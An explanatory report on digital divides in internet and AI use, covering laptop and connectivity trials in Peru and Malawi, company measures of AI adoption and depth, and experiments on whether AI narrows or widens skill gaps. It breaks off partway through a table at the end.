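
According to Feng and colleagues' summary, the Dutch researcher Jan van Dijk described getting online as a sequence of four stages: motivation to use the technology, physical access to it, the skills to operate it, and actual use. Someone can drop out at any stage. A retired person might have a tablet but no wish to turn it on, while a job applicant might have the motivation and access but not know how to attach a CV to an email.

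A later stage, such as skills, can become more unequal while an earlier one, such as access, becomes more equal, partly because the people who come online last are often those who find it hardest. In an imaginary town, only enthusiasts are online at first, and all of them can find a tax form. Years later everyone is online, but some of the newcomers cannot find the form.

| | Graduates | Everyone else | Gap |
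|---|---|---|---|
| Early on: share online | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Early on: users who can find a tax form | 100% | 100% | none |
| Later: share online | 100% | 100% | none |
| Later: users who can find a tax form | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

A skills gap has appeared among internet users where there was none, although nobody has become less able. Across the whole town, the gap has narrowed from 40 percentage points to 30. Early on, 50% of all graduates and 10% of everyone else could find the form online. A study of internet users alone would therefore find growing inequality even though the town as a whole was becoming more equal.

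Inequality can also grow in ways that leave people worse off. If the tax office stops printing paper forms because everyone is online, the 10% of graduates and 40% of everyone else who cannot find the form there can no longer get it. Hargittai suggested that people who find searching difficult might become discouraged, spend less time online and so never improve. The same skill can also be worth more to people who already have advantages. Two people might search for jobs equally well, but the one with better qualifications and savings to pay for a move will probably gain more.

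### Laptops for rural Peru

If lack of access were the main obstacle, giving people the technology should improve their lives. One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried this by designing a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor regions. Peru's government bought more than 900,000 of them. Each cost about $200, nearly half of what Peru spent on a primary pupil in a year.

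Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, tested the programme with a randomised trial in 319 small rural primary schools, 209 of which received laptops. After about 15 months, those schools had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the others. In the previous week, 82% of pupils with laptops had used a computer at school, compared with 26% of the others, and 42% had used one at home, compared with 4%.

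Pupils who received laptops did not improve in maths or language. The estimated effect on their scores was 0.003 standard deviations, though the margin of error allowed for a gain of about 0.1, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The laptops came with 200 books, but pupils read no more than before. Computer logs showed that much of the use was for word processing, calculators, games, music and recording. Teachers had no clear instructions about which activities suited which lessons, and hardly any of the schools had internet access. Pupils did slightly better on tests of reasoning and verbal fluency, but Cristia and colleagues called that evidence inconclusive in the 2017 version of their paper.

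Fifteen months may be too short for a school to learn to use computers well. *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed pupils for about ten years in a separate group of 531 schools, which the government had also assigned at random. It found no significant effect on secondary school scores, on completing primary or secondary school, or on university enrolment. In a 2026 summary, Cueto and colleagues say they can rule out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade scores. Some comparison schools later received laptops, which would tend to hide a benefit, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

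A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools helps explain the failure. The programme made teachers 35 percentage points more likely to have been trained, but they were no better with computers or the internet than other teachers, and classroom use rose only a little. Pupils became better at using the laptops, by 0.4 standard deviations according to a 2024 draft by Cueto and colleagues, but not at using the internet. The programme narrowed a gap in access and a small part of the gap in skills, but had no measurable effect on the outcomes it was meant to improve.

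### Internet access that raised test scores

Peru also provides evidence that access can help. Its government connected thousands of schools to the internet in different years. *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021) used this staggered rollout to compare second-graders' scores in the same school before and after it was connected. The data covered more than two million pupils in 23,318 primary schools. In the first year after connection, scores were 0.028 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.018 higher in reading. After five years, the gains had reached 0.111 in maths and 0.063 in reading.

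Each year's scores came from different second-graders, so the growth came from schools getting better at using the internet. By the fifth year, schools were 30% more likely to have a teacher with formal computer training than before they were connected. Similarly, factories made their larger gains from electric motors only after owners had reorganised the work.

Schools needed electricity and a secure computer room to qualify, and larger ones had priority, so this was not a randomised trial. But scores had not been rising unusually fast in schools that were about to be connected, and changes in textbooks, computers and buildings did not explain the gains. It is less certain that the trained teachers caused the growth, because the evidence shows only that the two rose together.

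*Restricted Access* (Derksen, Michaud-Leclerc and Souza, 2022) reports a randomised trial in government boarding schools in Malawi. Randomly chosen secondary students could use Wikipedia, but no other part of the internet, in a room open on evenings and weekends. The four schools had no internet access of their own and banned mobile phones, according to The Jerusalem Post. These students spent an average of an hour and 20 minutes a week online, and each opened more than 800 different pages. Their English exam scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Students who had started in the lower half gained 0.20, while stronger students had no measurable gain.

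### What made the difference

| Programme | What pupils received | Effect on scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One Laptop per Child, rural Peru | A laptop, almost always without internet | None found |
| Home internet trial, Lima | A laptop and internet access at home | None found |
| School internet, Peru | A connection at school, followed by more teachers with computer training | Maths up 0.03 in the first year and 0.11 after five |
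| Wikipedia trial, Malawi | Wikipedia only, in a room at school | English up 0.10 |

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Children Benefit from Internet Access?* describes a trial in Lima in which children who received internet access at home became better at using computers and the internet but did not improve in maths or reading. Derksen and colleagues report that those children mostly used the internet for videos, social media and games. This suggests that being offline does not fully explain why the laptops failed. Trained teachers are not essential, because the students in Malawi had no help from theirs.

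The most likely explanation is that access raised scores where something directed pupils towards learning. This was probably teachers in the connected Peruvian schools and the lack of anything else to do online in Malawi. That explanation fits all four results, but other differences could matter too. The Malawian students were old enough to read well, for instance, while the laptop programme served some of Peru's poorest primary schools. Still, the laptop trials show that supplying access is not enough to raise scores.

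### Preference or disadvantage

People who are online also use the internet for different things. In early studies that Daepp and Slaughter cite, better-educated users were more likely to look for information, read news and send email, while less educated users were more likely to spend time on social media. Yet Feng and colleagues combined 71 articles and found that better-educated people were more likely to use social media at all. Both can be true if better-educated people are more likely to join social media but spend a smaller share of their time on it.

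Someone who watches football clips and never reads about elections may simply prefer football. Researchers who call every such difference a divide risk treating their own habits as the standard for everyone else. *From the Digital Divide to the Democratic Divide* offers some support for this objection by linking political use of the web to motivation as well as skill.

But preference cannot explain why 39% of Hargittai's sample tried and failed to find a comparison of candidates. She also found that first-year college students' skills and patterns of use varied with their parents' education, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Communications scholar and Northwestern University professor Eszter Hargittai *03*. Tastes can also run in families. Feng and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that class shapes what people come to like. His argument may often be true,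 but it is hard to test because a researcher could use it to explain almost any choice.

It is more useful to ask whether people could use the internet differently if they wanted to. Someone who ignores political sites but could find one in a minute is expressing a preference. A person who looks for one and gives up after ten minutes is at a disadvantage, regardless of their tastes. People's needs also affect how they use a technology. Among early users of a free Microsoft chatbot in 2024, those in poorer countries used it more for schoolwork and less for leisure than those in richer countries.

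## Who uses AI and how deeply

Much of the evidence on who uses AI comes from companies that sell it, because they can see what people do with their products. Microsoft's measure, which covers the most countries, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 28.8% in the Global North, or wealthy industrialised countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). Microsoft (2026) gives the first-quarter figures, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives those for late 2025.

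| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

In the latest quarter, the gap between the North and the South in the share of people using AI grew by half a percentage point, but the ratio between the two shares stayed roughly flat. The share rose by 4.7% of its previous level in the North and by 5.2% in the South. The ratio fell slightly, but this could be due to rounding.

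For the quarter before, IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reported that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, with gains of 2.8 and 1.3, but relative to earlier levels, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

At its latest pace of 0.8 percentage points a quarter, AI use in the Global South would take about four years to reach the North's present level. Even so, Microsoft's global average of 18.8% implies that the South has about 80% of the world's working-age people and therefore about two-thirds of AI users.

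### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft cannot see most of the AI use it is trying to count. It collects telemetry, which is data that computers send back automatically, mainly from Windows machines whose owners allow it. These data record visits to AI sites. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft turns them into a national figure:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × access to computers × mobile factor

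Suppose 30% of the Windows users Microsoft observes in some country visit an AI site, and the access factor is 0.4. Then about 12% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones account for 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes the same ratio holds for AI use, which adds another 18%. Some people use both, so Misra and colleagues subtract 12% of 18%, or about 2%, and arrive at 28%. They concede that this probably still counts some people twice, since someone who uses AI on a computer is more likely than average to use it on a phone.

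Only the 30% figure is based on observed AI use. In countries where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends mostly on the assumption about phones.

Misra and colleagues base the access factor on the number of devices per person, not the share of people with a computer. They rescale that number so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and the best-equipped countries get 1. They set a minimum because the estimates for the poorest countries would otherwise have been unrealistically low, so estimated AI use in those countries depends partly on the minimum they chose.

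In parts of Europe, most people refuse to share their data. For such countries, Misra and colleagues mix the country's own figure with the global average, in equal parts if its sharing rate is half the world's average. This pulls down the estimates for countries that use AI heavily, so the true gap between North and South could be larger than it appears. Microsoft has so little data on many countries in sub-Saharan Africa that it uses a regional average. Misra and colleagues grouped eight East African countries this way, so their figures cannot be used to compare AI use in Tanzania and Ethiopia.

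### A single visit counts as use

Microsoft counts anyone who visited any of 19 AI tools at least once during the period, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once in April counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so the figure mostly measures access, the first level of the digital divide. The 2025 figures cover six months, while the later ones cover three. Because a longer period includes more occasional users, the true rise into 2026 may have been larger than the table shows.

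Microsoft's list of tools also leaves out some newer AI services. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft plans to widen the measure in its next report and expects China's figure especially to rise. *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, in The Straits Times, gives an estimate of 16.4% for China in the first quarter. China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so a ten-point rise in its figure would raise the South's average by more than two points. That is over four times as much as the gap widened in the latest quarter, and it would happen without any change in people's behaviour.

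The American figure may also be too low. Microsoft estimated that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI for any purpose in the first quarter. But in the surveys behind *Mind the Gap*, 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so workers who use AI for their jobs would make up about 30% of working-age Americans. Microsoft's figure therefore leaves almost no room for students, people without jobs and people who use AI only at home. Survey respondents may exaggerate, but Microsoft also captures only part of the use on Apple devices, as The Straits Times notes.

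The national figures are still useful for identifying large differences. Misra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per person, but use also varies widely among rich countries. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI was 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 49.4% in Norway and 30.6% in Finland. The gap between Norway and Finland is wider than the gap between the averages for North and South.

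### States converge while countries do not

Anthropic measures how much people use its own products, so its figures reflect the difference between one visit and daily use. Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February with earlier samples. Within the United States, the ten states with the most use per person accounted for 38% of per-person usage, down from 40% in the previous report. The top 20 countries accounted for 48%, up from 45%.

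These shares are calculated as if every place had the same population. If people in three countries sent six, three and one messages each, the first country would have 60% of per-person usage, however small its population.

AI use is evening out across American states, but more slowly than before. Anthropic now estimates that the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, compared with its earlier estimate of two to five. The gaps between countries are not closing. American states share a language and a currency, and a subscription costs about the same relative to income in most of them. Countries differ much more in all of these, which may be why their gaps persist.

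The rise in concentration among countries is weak evidence about AI use as a whole. If people in poorer countries were switching to cheaper models, Claude's users would become more concentrated in rich countries even if AI users overall did not. School holidays could also have contributed to the rise. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude's website and app in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on a break. If poorer countries rely more on AI for schoolwork, their usage would have fallen most.

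### Schoolwork in poor countries, leisure in rich ones

Daepp and Slaughter found evidence that chatbot users in poorer countries do more schoolwork with them. They sampled 686,722 conversations from 54,841 people who had repeatedly used Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, with up to 250 people from each of 227 countries and territories. A language model sorted the conversations by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. Its labels matched those of one of two human reviewers 74% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers' labels matched each other.

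In two-thirds of the countries, most people used AI mainly for schooling. Schooling's share was higher in poorer countries (its correlation with national income per person was −0.64). Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries (−0.38), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in early studies of the internet.

Daepp and Slaughter offer several explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI in every country, so they would make up a larger share of users where adoption has only just begun. Workers in rich countries may have moved to paid products such as ChatGPT and Claude for work, so their remaining use of Copilot would be mostly for leisure. Or people in poorer countries may need more help with learning.

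Microsoft's more recent data show a similar pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, people in the South used AI relatively more for learning and gaining new skills, while people in the North used it more to look for information and recommendations, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The pattern is therefore probably not limited to one free chatbot in 2024, though students could still be over-represented among the South's users. It is also unclear how much pupils learn, because Daepp and Slaughter's schooling category covers anything that looks like a school assignment, including requests for the chatbot to do the homework.

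### Which languages people use

Daepp and Slaughter also found that users in Asia and Africa wrote to the chatbot in English more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest. One reason may be that models perform worse in the languages of those regions. In their comparison of 15 models, average scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning were 65% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41% in African ones. Languages that scored below about 65%, even Arabic, were used less than a hundredth as much as English in the conversations.

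Models' poor performance in languages with little text online is probably not the only reason speakers of those languages use AI less. Many of them have no internet connection, and in poorer countries the first people to adopt AI may be those who went to English-language schools. Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test: checking whether AI use in a language rises after a new model handles it better. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to such improvements, and South Korea's share rose by 3.5 points in one quarter to 40.6%. But Microsoft did not separate the effect of language from other causes.

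### Reasoning tokens as a measure of depth

Someone can use a chatbot every day and only ask it about the weather. OpenAI measures depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates as it works through a problem before answering. In January 2026, it found that among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, the one at the 95th percentile used seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber. The heavy users' messages used nearly three times as much reasoning each, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages.

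OpenAI's employees used, on average, 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and more than five times as much per message. These figures exclude Codex, the tool many of its engineers use most. But a few very heavy users can raise an average far above the median.

Tokens measure effort, which is only loosely related to value. A short answer about a dangerous drug interaction could be worth more than a long spreadsheet. A model usually reasons for longer about a hard question, but it may also do so when a question is confusingly worded, and a more efficient model can reach the same answer with fewer tokens. In a later report, Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations that usually do each task. Marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn about twice as much. But pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth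 as many tokens as statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

Message counts can misrepresent how deeply people use AI. Anthropic found that a typical conversation that produced a blog post in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request from a person. Counting messages would make the person who handed over the whole job look like the lighter user.

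OpenAI uses the sevenfold gap between typical and heavy users to measure the capability overhang, though it admits that heavy use is an imperfect substitute for the most that AI can do. Kirby Plessas, who plans parties with ChatGPT, might be far below the 95th percentile and still get everything she wants from it. The sevenfold gap also comes from a single snapshot, so it doesn't support OpenAI's claim that the overhang is "widening". OpenAI's later finding that the firms that use AI most have pulled further ahead of typical ones is better evidence of change.

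According to OpenAI, among people who actively used ChatGPT through an employer's paid plan, 19% had never tried its data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never searched the web with it. Some had no data to analyse, but web search would probably help at times in almost any office job.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in describing light use as a problem. It uses the same report to advertise its programmes for governments, including training, certificates and support for start-ups, as ways to close the overhang. The token counts are probably accurate, and OpenAI discloses several of their weaknesses. Its commercial interest is a greater concern for its claim that countries need to use AI more deeply, because token counts don't measure how much anyone would gain from doing so.

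### Why subscribers in Pakistan look so advanced

In OpenAI's data, subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the most reasoning on average, ahead of those in many much richer countries. Vietnam and Pakistan also ranked near the top for agent use.

This does not mean the typical Pakistani uses AI more deeply than the typical Dane. At $20 a month, a year of ChatGPT Plus costs more than a tenth of average income per person in Pakistan, so the people who pay for it probably have demanding work for it. In a rich country, many people subscribe for convenience. If the keenest 1% subscribed in one country and the keenest 10% in another, the first country's subscribers would look more advanced even if the two populations were identical. OpenAI acknowledges this bias. Anthropic also found more complex use in some poorer countries, and attributed it to early adopters with technical jobs, who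 still make up most of the users there.

The comparison shows that some people in poor countries use AI as intensively as anyone. It also means that the average depth of use in Pakistan could fall as AI spreads to more casual users there, much as the last people to get online lowered the average skill of internet users.

Comparisons that include people on free plans avoid the bias from price, but they are still biased by who has an account. Among all ChatGPT account holders, those in Singapore sent more than three times as many coding messages per person as those in a typical country. For information seeking and creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead of a typical country.

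### Pay and education within countries

Younger and better-educated people are more likely to use AI, according to several studies that Daepp and Slaughter cite. Office and professional workers were over-represented among the first users. Education and occupation are related to income, so better-paid people probably use AI more too.

Anthropic provides some indirect evidence on how deeply people use AI. Work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, and had about 1.5 times as many user turns. About 44% of the link between wages and tokens arose because work matched to better-paid occupations involved outputs that take more computing, such as apps.

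But these are the usual wages for the task, and the user may earn much more or less. A student who asks Claude to value a company counts as a financial analyst. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 of its regular users, 23% worked in management, yet management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The figures are therefore better evidence that people use AI more intensively for well-paid work than that well-paid people use it more intensively.

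### Practice or selection

People who start late have had less practice, and Anthropic's March report offers some evidence that practice matters. It found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations more often than newer users did.

Anthropic's simplest analysis directly compares the success rates of experienced users and newcomers. But experienced users might succeed more often only because they choose easier tasks. Suppose that Claude succeeds in 80% of coding conversations and 60% of others, regardless of the user's experience. If coding makes up 60% of experienced users' conversations and 35% of newcomers', the experienced users will succeed 5 percentage points more often without being any better at using Claude. Anthropic therefore repeated the comparison within narrow kinds of request, such as financial analysis of a particular company,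 and then added further controls.

| What the comparison holds constant | Experienced users' advantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| The task and the kind of request | about 3 points |
| Also the model, the type of use and the country | about 4 points |

The fall from 5 to 3 suggests that some of the advantage came from the choice of tasks. The rise from 3 to 4 implies that, for a given task, experienced users were slightly more often in situations where Claude does worse, such as with a particular model or type of use.

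None of these controls removes differences between the people. Those who signed up early were more likely to be programmers or otherwise technical, and may have been better at explaining what they wanted from the start. Another of Anthropic's results suggests that such differences are large. Users' requests took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each year since the user had signed up. Using a chatbot is unlikely to educate people that fast, so differences between earlier and later users probably explain much of this trend.

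Survivorship bias is a separate problem, because people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Suppose 100 people sign up, half of whom succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 65%, for an average of 70%. If 40 of the weaker half quit within six months and nobody improves, the remaining 60 will still average just over 73%. That advantage of more than 3 points is about as large as the one Anthropic found.

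The success rates are also uncertain because Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, and it may have judged more leniently when people wrote clearly.

Some learning is still likely. Experienced users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a result and less likely to hand over a task with one instruction, which looks like a habit people could pick up from practice. But 4 points is best read as a rough upper limit on the effect of six months' experience, since selection and survivorship would both push the figure up. To separate learning from these effects, Anthropic could follow people from the day they sign up and compare the early results of those who stay with those of people who leave.

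## Whether AI narrows or widens differences in skill

Two people with the same AI subscription and the same amount of practice using it can still differ in their skill at the work itself. The levelling hypothesis holds that AI brings weaker performers closer to strong ones, because it supplies skills that the strong already have. The amplifying hypothesis holds that AI multiplies what people can already do, so the strong gain most.

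If AI narrows differences in skill, giving it to everyone should shrink the spread of performance, and people's earlier results should predict their later ones less well. If AI widens those differences, the spread should grow, and earlier results should predict later ones at least as well as before. Researchers have found both patterns, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the tasks they gave people.

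### Adding, multiplying and replacing

Suppose a weaker worker produces 20 units a day without AI and a stronger one produces 40. The table shows several ways AI could change their output.

| Effect of AI | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| Adds 20 units to each | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Doubles each worker's output | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2 |
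| Does the whole job, producing 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubles the weaker worker's output and triples the stronger one's | 40 | 120 | 80 | 3 |

If AI adds the same amount to every worker's output, the ratio between a stronger and a weaker worker's output shrinks, but the difference stays the same. Doubling everyone's output keeps the ratio constant and doubles the difference. A researcher who measures percentage gains would call the doubling neutral, even though the income gap between two people paid by the unit would double. The ratio and the difference both grow only if the stronger worker's output rises by a larger factor than the weaker worker's.

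When AI replaces what the workers contribute, the difference in their output disappears, provided that the AI is better than both of them. If the AI could produce only 30 units alone, the weaker worker would hand the job over and the stronger one would keep doing it, leaving a difference of 10 units.

### When AI supplies the answer

The best-known early experiments found that AI narrowed differences in performance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email, in January and February 2023. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT. It cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

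Grades on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among people with it. First-task grades therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in second-task grades without ChatGPT and 2% with it. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had done well kept their high grades. Low and high scorers both saved about ten minutes, so ChatGPT narrowed the differences in quality but not in speed.

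In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT came close to doing the whole job. Most people submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher on average than those for its raw output. The tasks also suited ChatGPT well, because each could be described in a short prompt and none required inside knowledge of a company or careful fact-checking. Noy and Zhang expected smaller direct gains in real jobs, where human skill would matter more.

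Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that AI narrowed differences in performance in a real workplace. They studied 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and workers could edit or ignore them. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers, but hardly changed among the best. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not.

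The likely reason is that the assistant passed on the methods of the best staff. Language models can learn what distinguishes good work from bad by training on examples of both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. The best workers had little to learn from the assistant's suggestions. They still followed them more often over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations.

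AI may narrow differences in skill partly by making top performers worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI disrupted the work of the best performers. AI also improved how staff dealt with customers, but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

People whom an employer has already chosen for the same job probably differ less than people in general. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 adults in Argentina with different levels of education. Each read several sources about a business problem and answered an email from an imaginary boss, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated people and 0.83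 among more educated people, which narrowed the gap between the groups by about three-quarters, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

More educated people still did slightly better with the assistant, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts and organised the work better. A gap of 0.20 standard deviations also remained when people who had used the assistant answered further questions without it.

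### When people have to judge the advice

Running a business differs from writing an email because the owner has to decide what to do with an AI's answer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave an AI business adviser to a randomly chosen subset of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but it had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit.

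That average hid a difference between weaker and stronger entrepreneurs. According to Otis and colleagues' published paper, those who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If both estimates are right, the adviser would widen a twofold lead to about 2.6-fold. The gain for strong performers is uncertain, but there is firmer evidence that the adviser's effect was better for them than for weak performers.

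Otis and colleagues found no sign that the two groups asked different questions or received different advice, and they attribute the difference in results to which advice each group followed. Suppose the AI suggests cutting prices, advertising more and finding a cheaper supplier. A shopkeeper who cuts the price of goods that already sell out will lose money, while one who sees that the real problem is the supplier and switches to a cheaper one will gain. Without AI, the first shopkeeper might have changed nothing and been better off.

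Judgement matters even where there is a right answer, because people have to notice when AI gets it wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide what to hand over to AI and how carefully to check it. In one of its settings, a worker succeeds 75% of the time and AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose two such workers hand everything to AI to save effort, then redo any mistakes they spot. In a simplified version of the model:

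- a worker who spots 80% of the mistakes gets 86% of the work right;
- a worker who spots 20% of them gets 70% right.

The two workers were equally good without AI, but with it one does better than before and the other does worse. A worker has to spot about 38% of the AI's mistakes to avoid doing worse. Workers who spot fewer might still hand the work to AI, because it saves them time and the lost quality may be hard to see.

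### When people have to find the problem

Before people can judge an AI's work, they have to think of something worth giving it. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested how much this matters in a trial with 515 start-ups. All the firms received technical training, access to leading models and credits for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

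*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that firms that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times as much revenue. One of these firms used AI to sort, check and price bids. It went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme without hiring any technical staff.

The gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the case studies widened the spread between firms, and a typical firm probably gained much less than the average. But *The Mapping Problem*, a commentary on the trial, notes that firms with technical founders gained no more than others, and neither did firms that were doing well at the start. The trial therefore doesn't clearly support either hypothesis, because those two measures could not have identified beforehand which firms would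 gain most. Finding a valuable use for AI may depend partly on luck, or on a skill that nobody measured.

The trial measures how much firms that already have the tools and technical training benefit from one kind of comprehension, knowing what the technology can do. Because every firm had AI, the trial does not show how AI itself affects the differences between firms.

### When people direct agents

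AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have not clearly reversed the early pattern of levelling, but they seem to have changed which skills separate people. The evidence is weaker than for chatbots because good experiments have become harder to run. In early 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August, but judged the results unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers may well gain the most from it.

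In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) instead used records of more than 100,000 developers, comparing each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. The percentage gains were larger for less active developers.

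This may not be levelling, because an inactive developer may be a very good one who is busy with other things. Percentage gains can also hide a growing difference. If one developer goes from 5 commits to 15 and another goes from 20 to 40, the first has the larger percentage gain, but the difference between them grows from 15 commits to 25. Much of the extra code never reached users, since software releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release.

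Other evidence suggests that experience helps people direct agents. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who looked at users of the coding tool Cursor. Experienced developers did particularly well with agents that need a person to specify the task. They were slightly more likely to plan with the agent before it wrote any code, and people who planned first accepted more of its work, though acceptance is only a rough sign that code is good.

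Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, covering about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Anthropic had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. By this measure, an accountant who has never written Python can be an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

| | Novices | More expert users |
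|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28% to 33% (intermediate or above) |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91% to 92% (intermediate or above) |
| Troubled sessions that users abandoned | 19% | 5% to 7% (everyone except novices) |
| Actions by Claude per request | 5 | 12 (experts) |

Understanding the subject appears to matter a great deal, but a working knowledge seems to give people most of the benefit. A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Agents may therefore be narrowing differences in the ability to write code while rewarding knowledge of what the code should do.

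These comparisons have two weaknesses. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so people whose sessions went badly may have looked more like novices. Anthropic also had no data on how the same people would have done without AI. If, for example, novices would have succeeded at 2% of their tasks alone and experts at 25%, then AI narrowed the gap, even though experts using AI still succeed about twice as often as novices using it.

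### Directing many agents at once

Small differences in skill could become large ones when people run several agents at the same time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's Codex run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The heaviest users inside OpenAI treat Codex more as a system for assigning, monitoring and reviewing several streams of work than as an assistant.

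Suppose one person's agents succeed at 30% of tasks and another's at 15%, roughly the rates Anthropic found for more expert users and novices. On a single task, the first person is twice as likely to succeed. But if the first can supervise 20 tasks a day and the second only 5, they will average 6 and 0.75 successful tasks a day, an eightfold difference. Johnston and colleagues measured activity, not the quality of the results, so their data cannot show how often this happens.

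Managing AI agents may draw on the same skills as managing people. In a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) found that people who led groups of AI agents well also led groups of humans well. If that holds at work, agents could give good managers an even larger advantage. *Agentic Interactions* found that people also vary widely in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their goals.

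People can learn some of this. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an education experiment in which brief training and a structured way of working with AI reduced the spread of performance without lowering the average.

### How levelling could turn into widening

Results from an experiment with one generation of AI may not hold for the next. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model people who do some tasks themselves and delegate others. In many of the cases they studied, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves.

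For example, say one consultant scores 8 at analysis and 6 with clients, and another scores 2 and 8. Each consultant's output is the sum of their two scores, and either can hand the analysis to AI if AI does it better than they do.

| AI's score at analysis | Output of the stronger analyst | Output of the weaker analyst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
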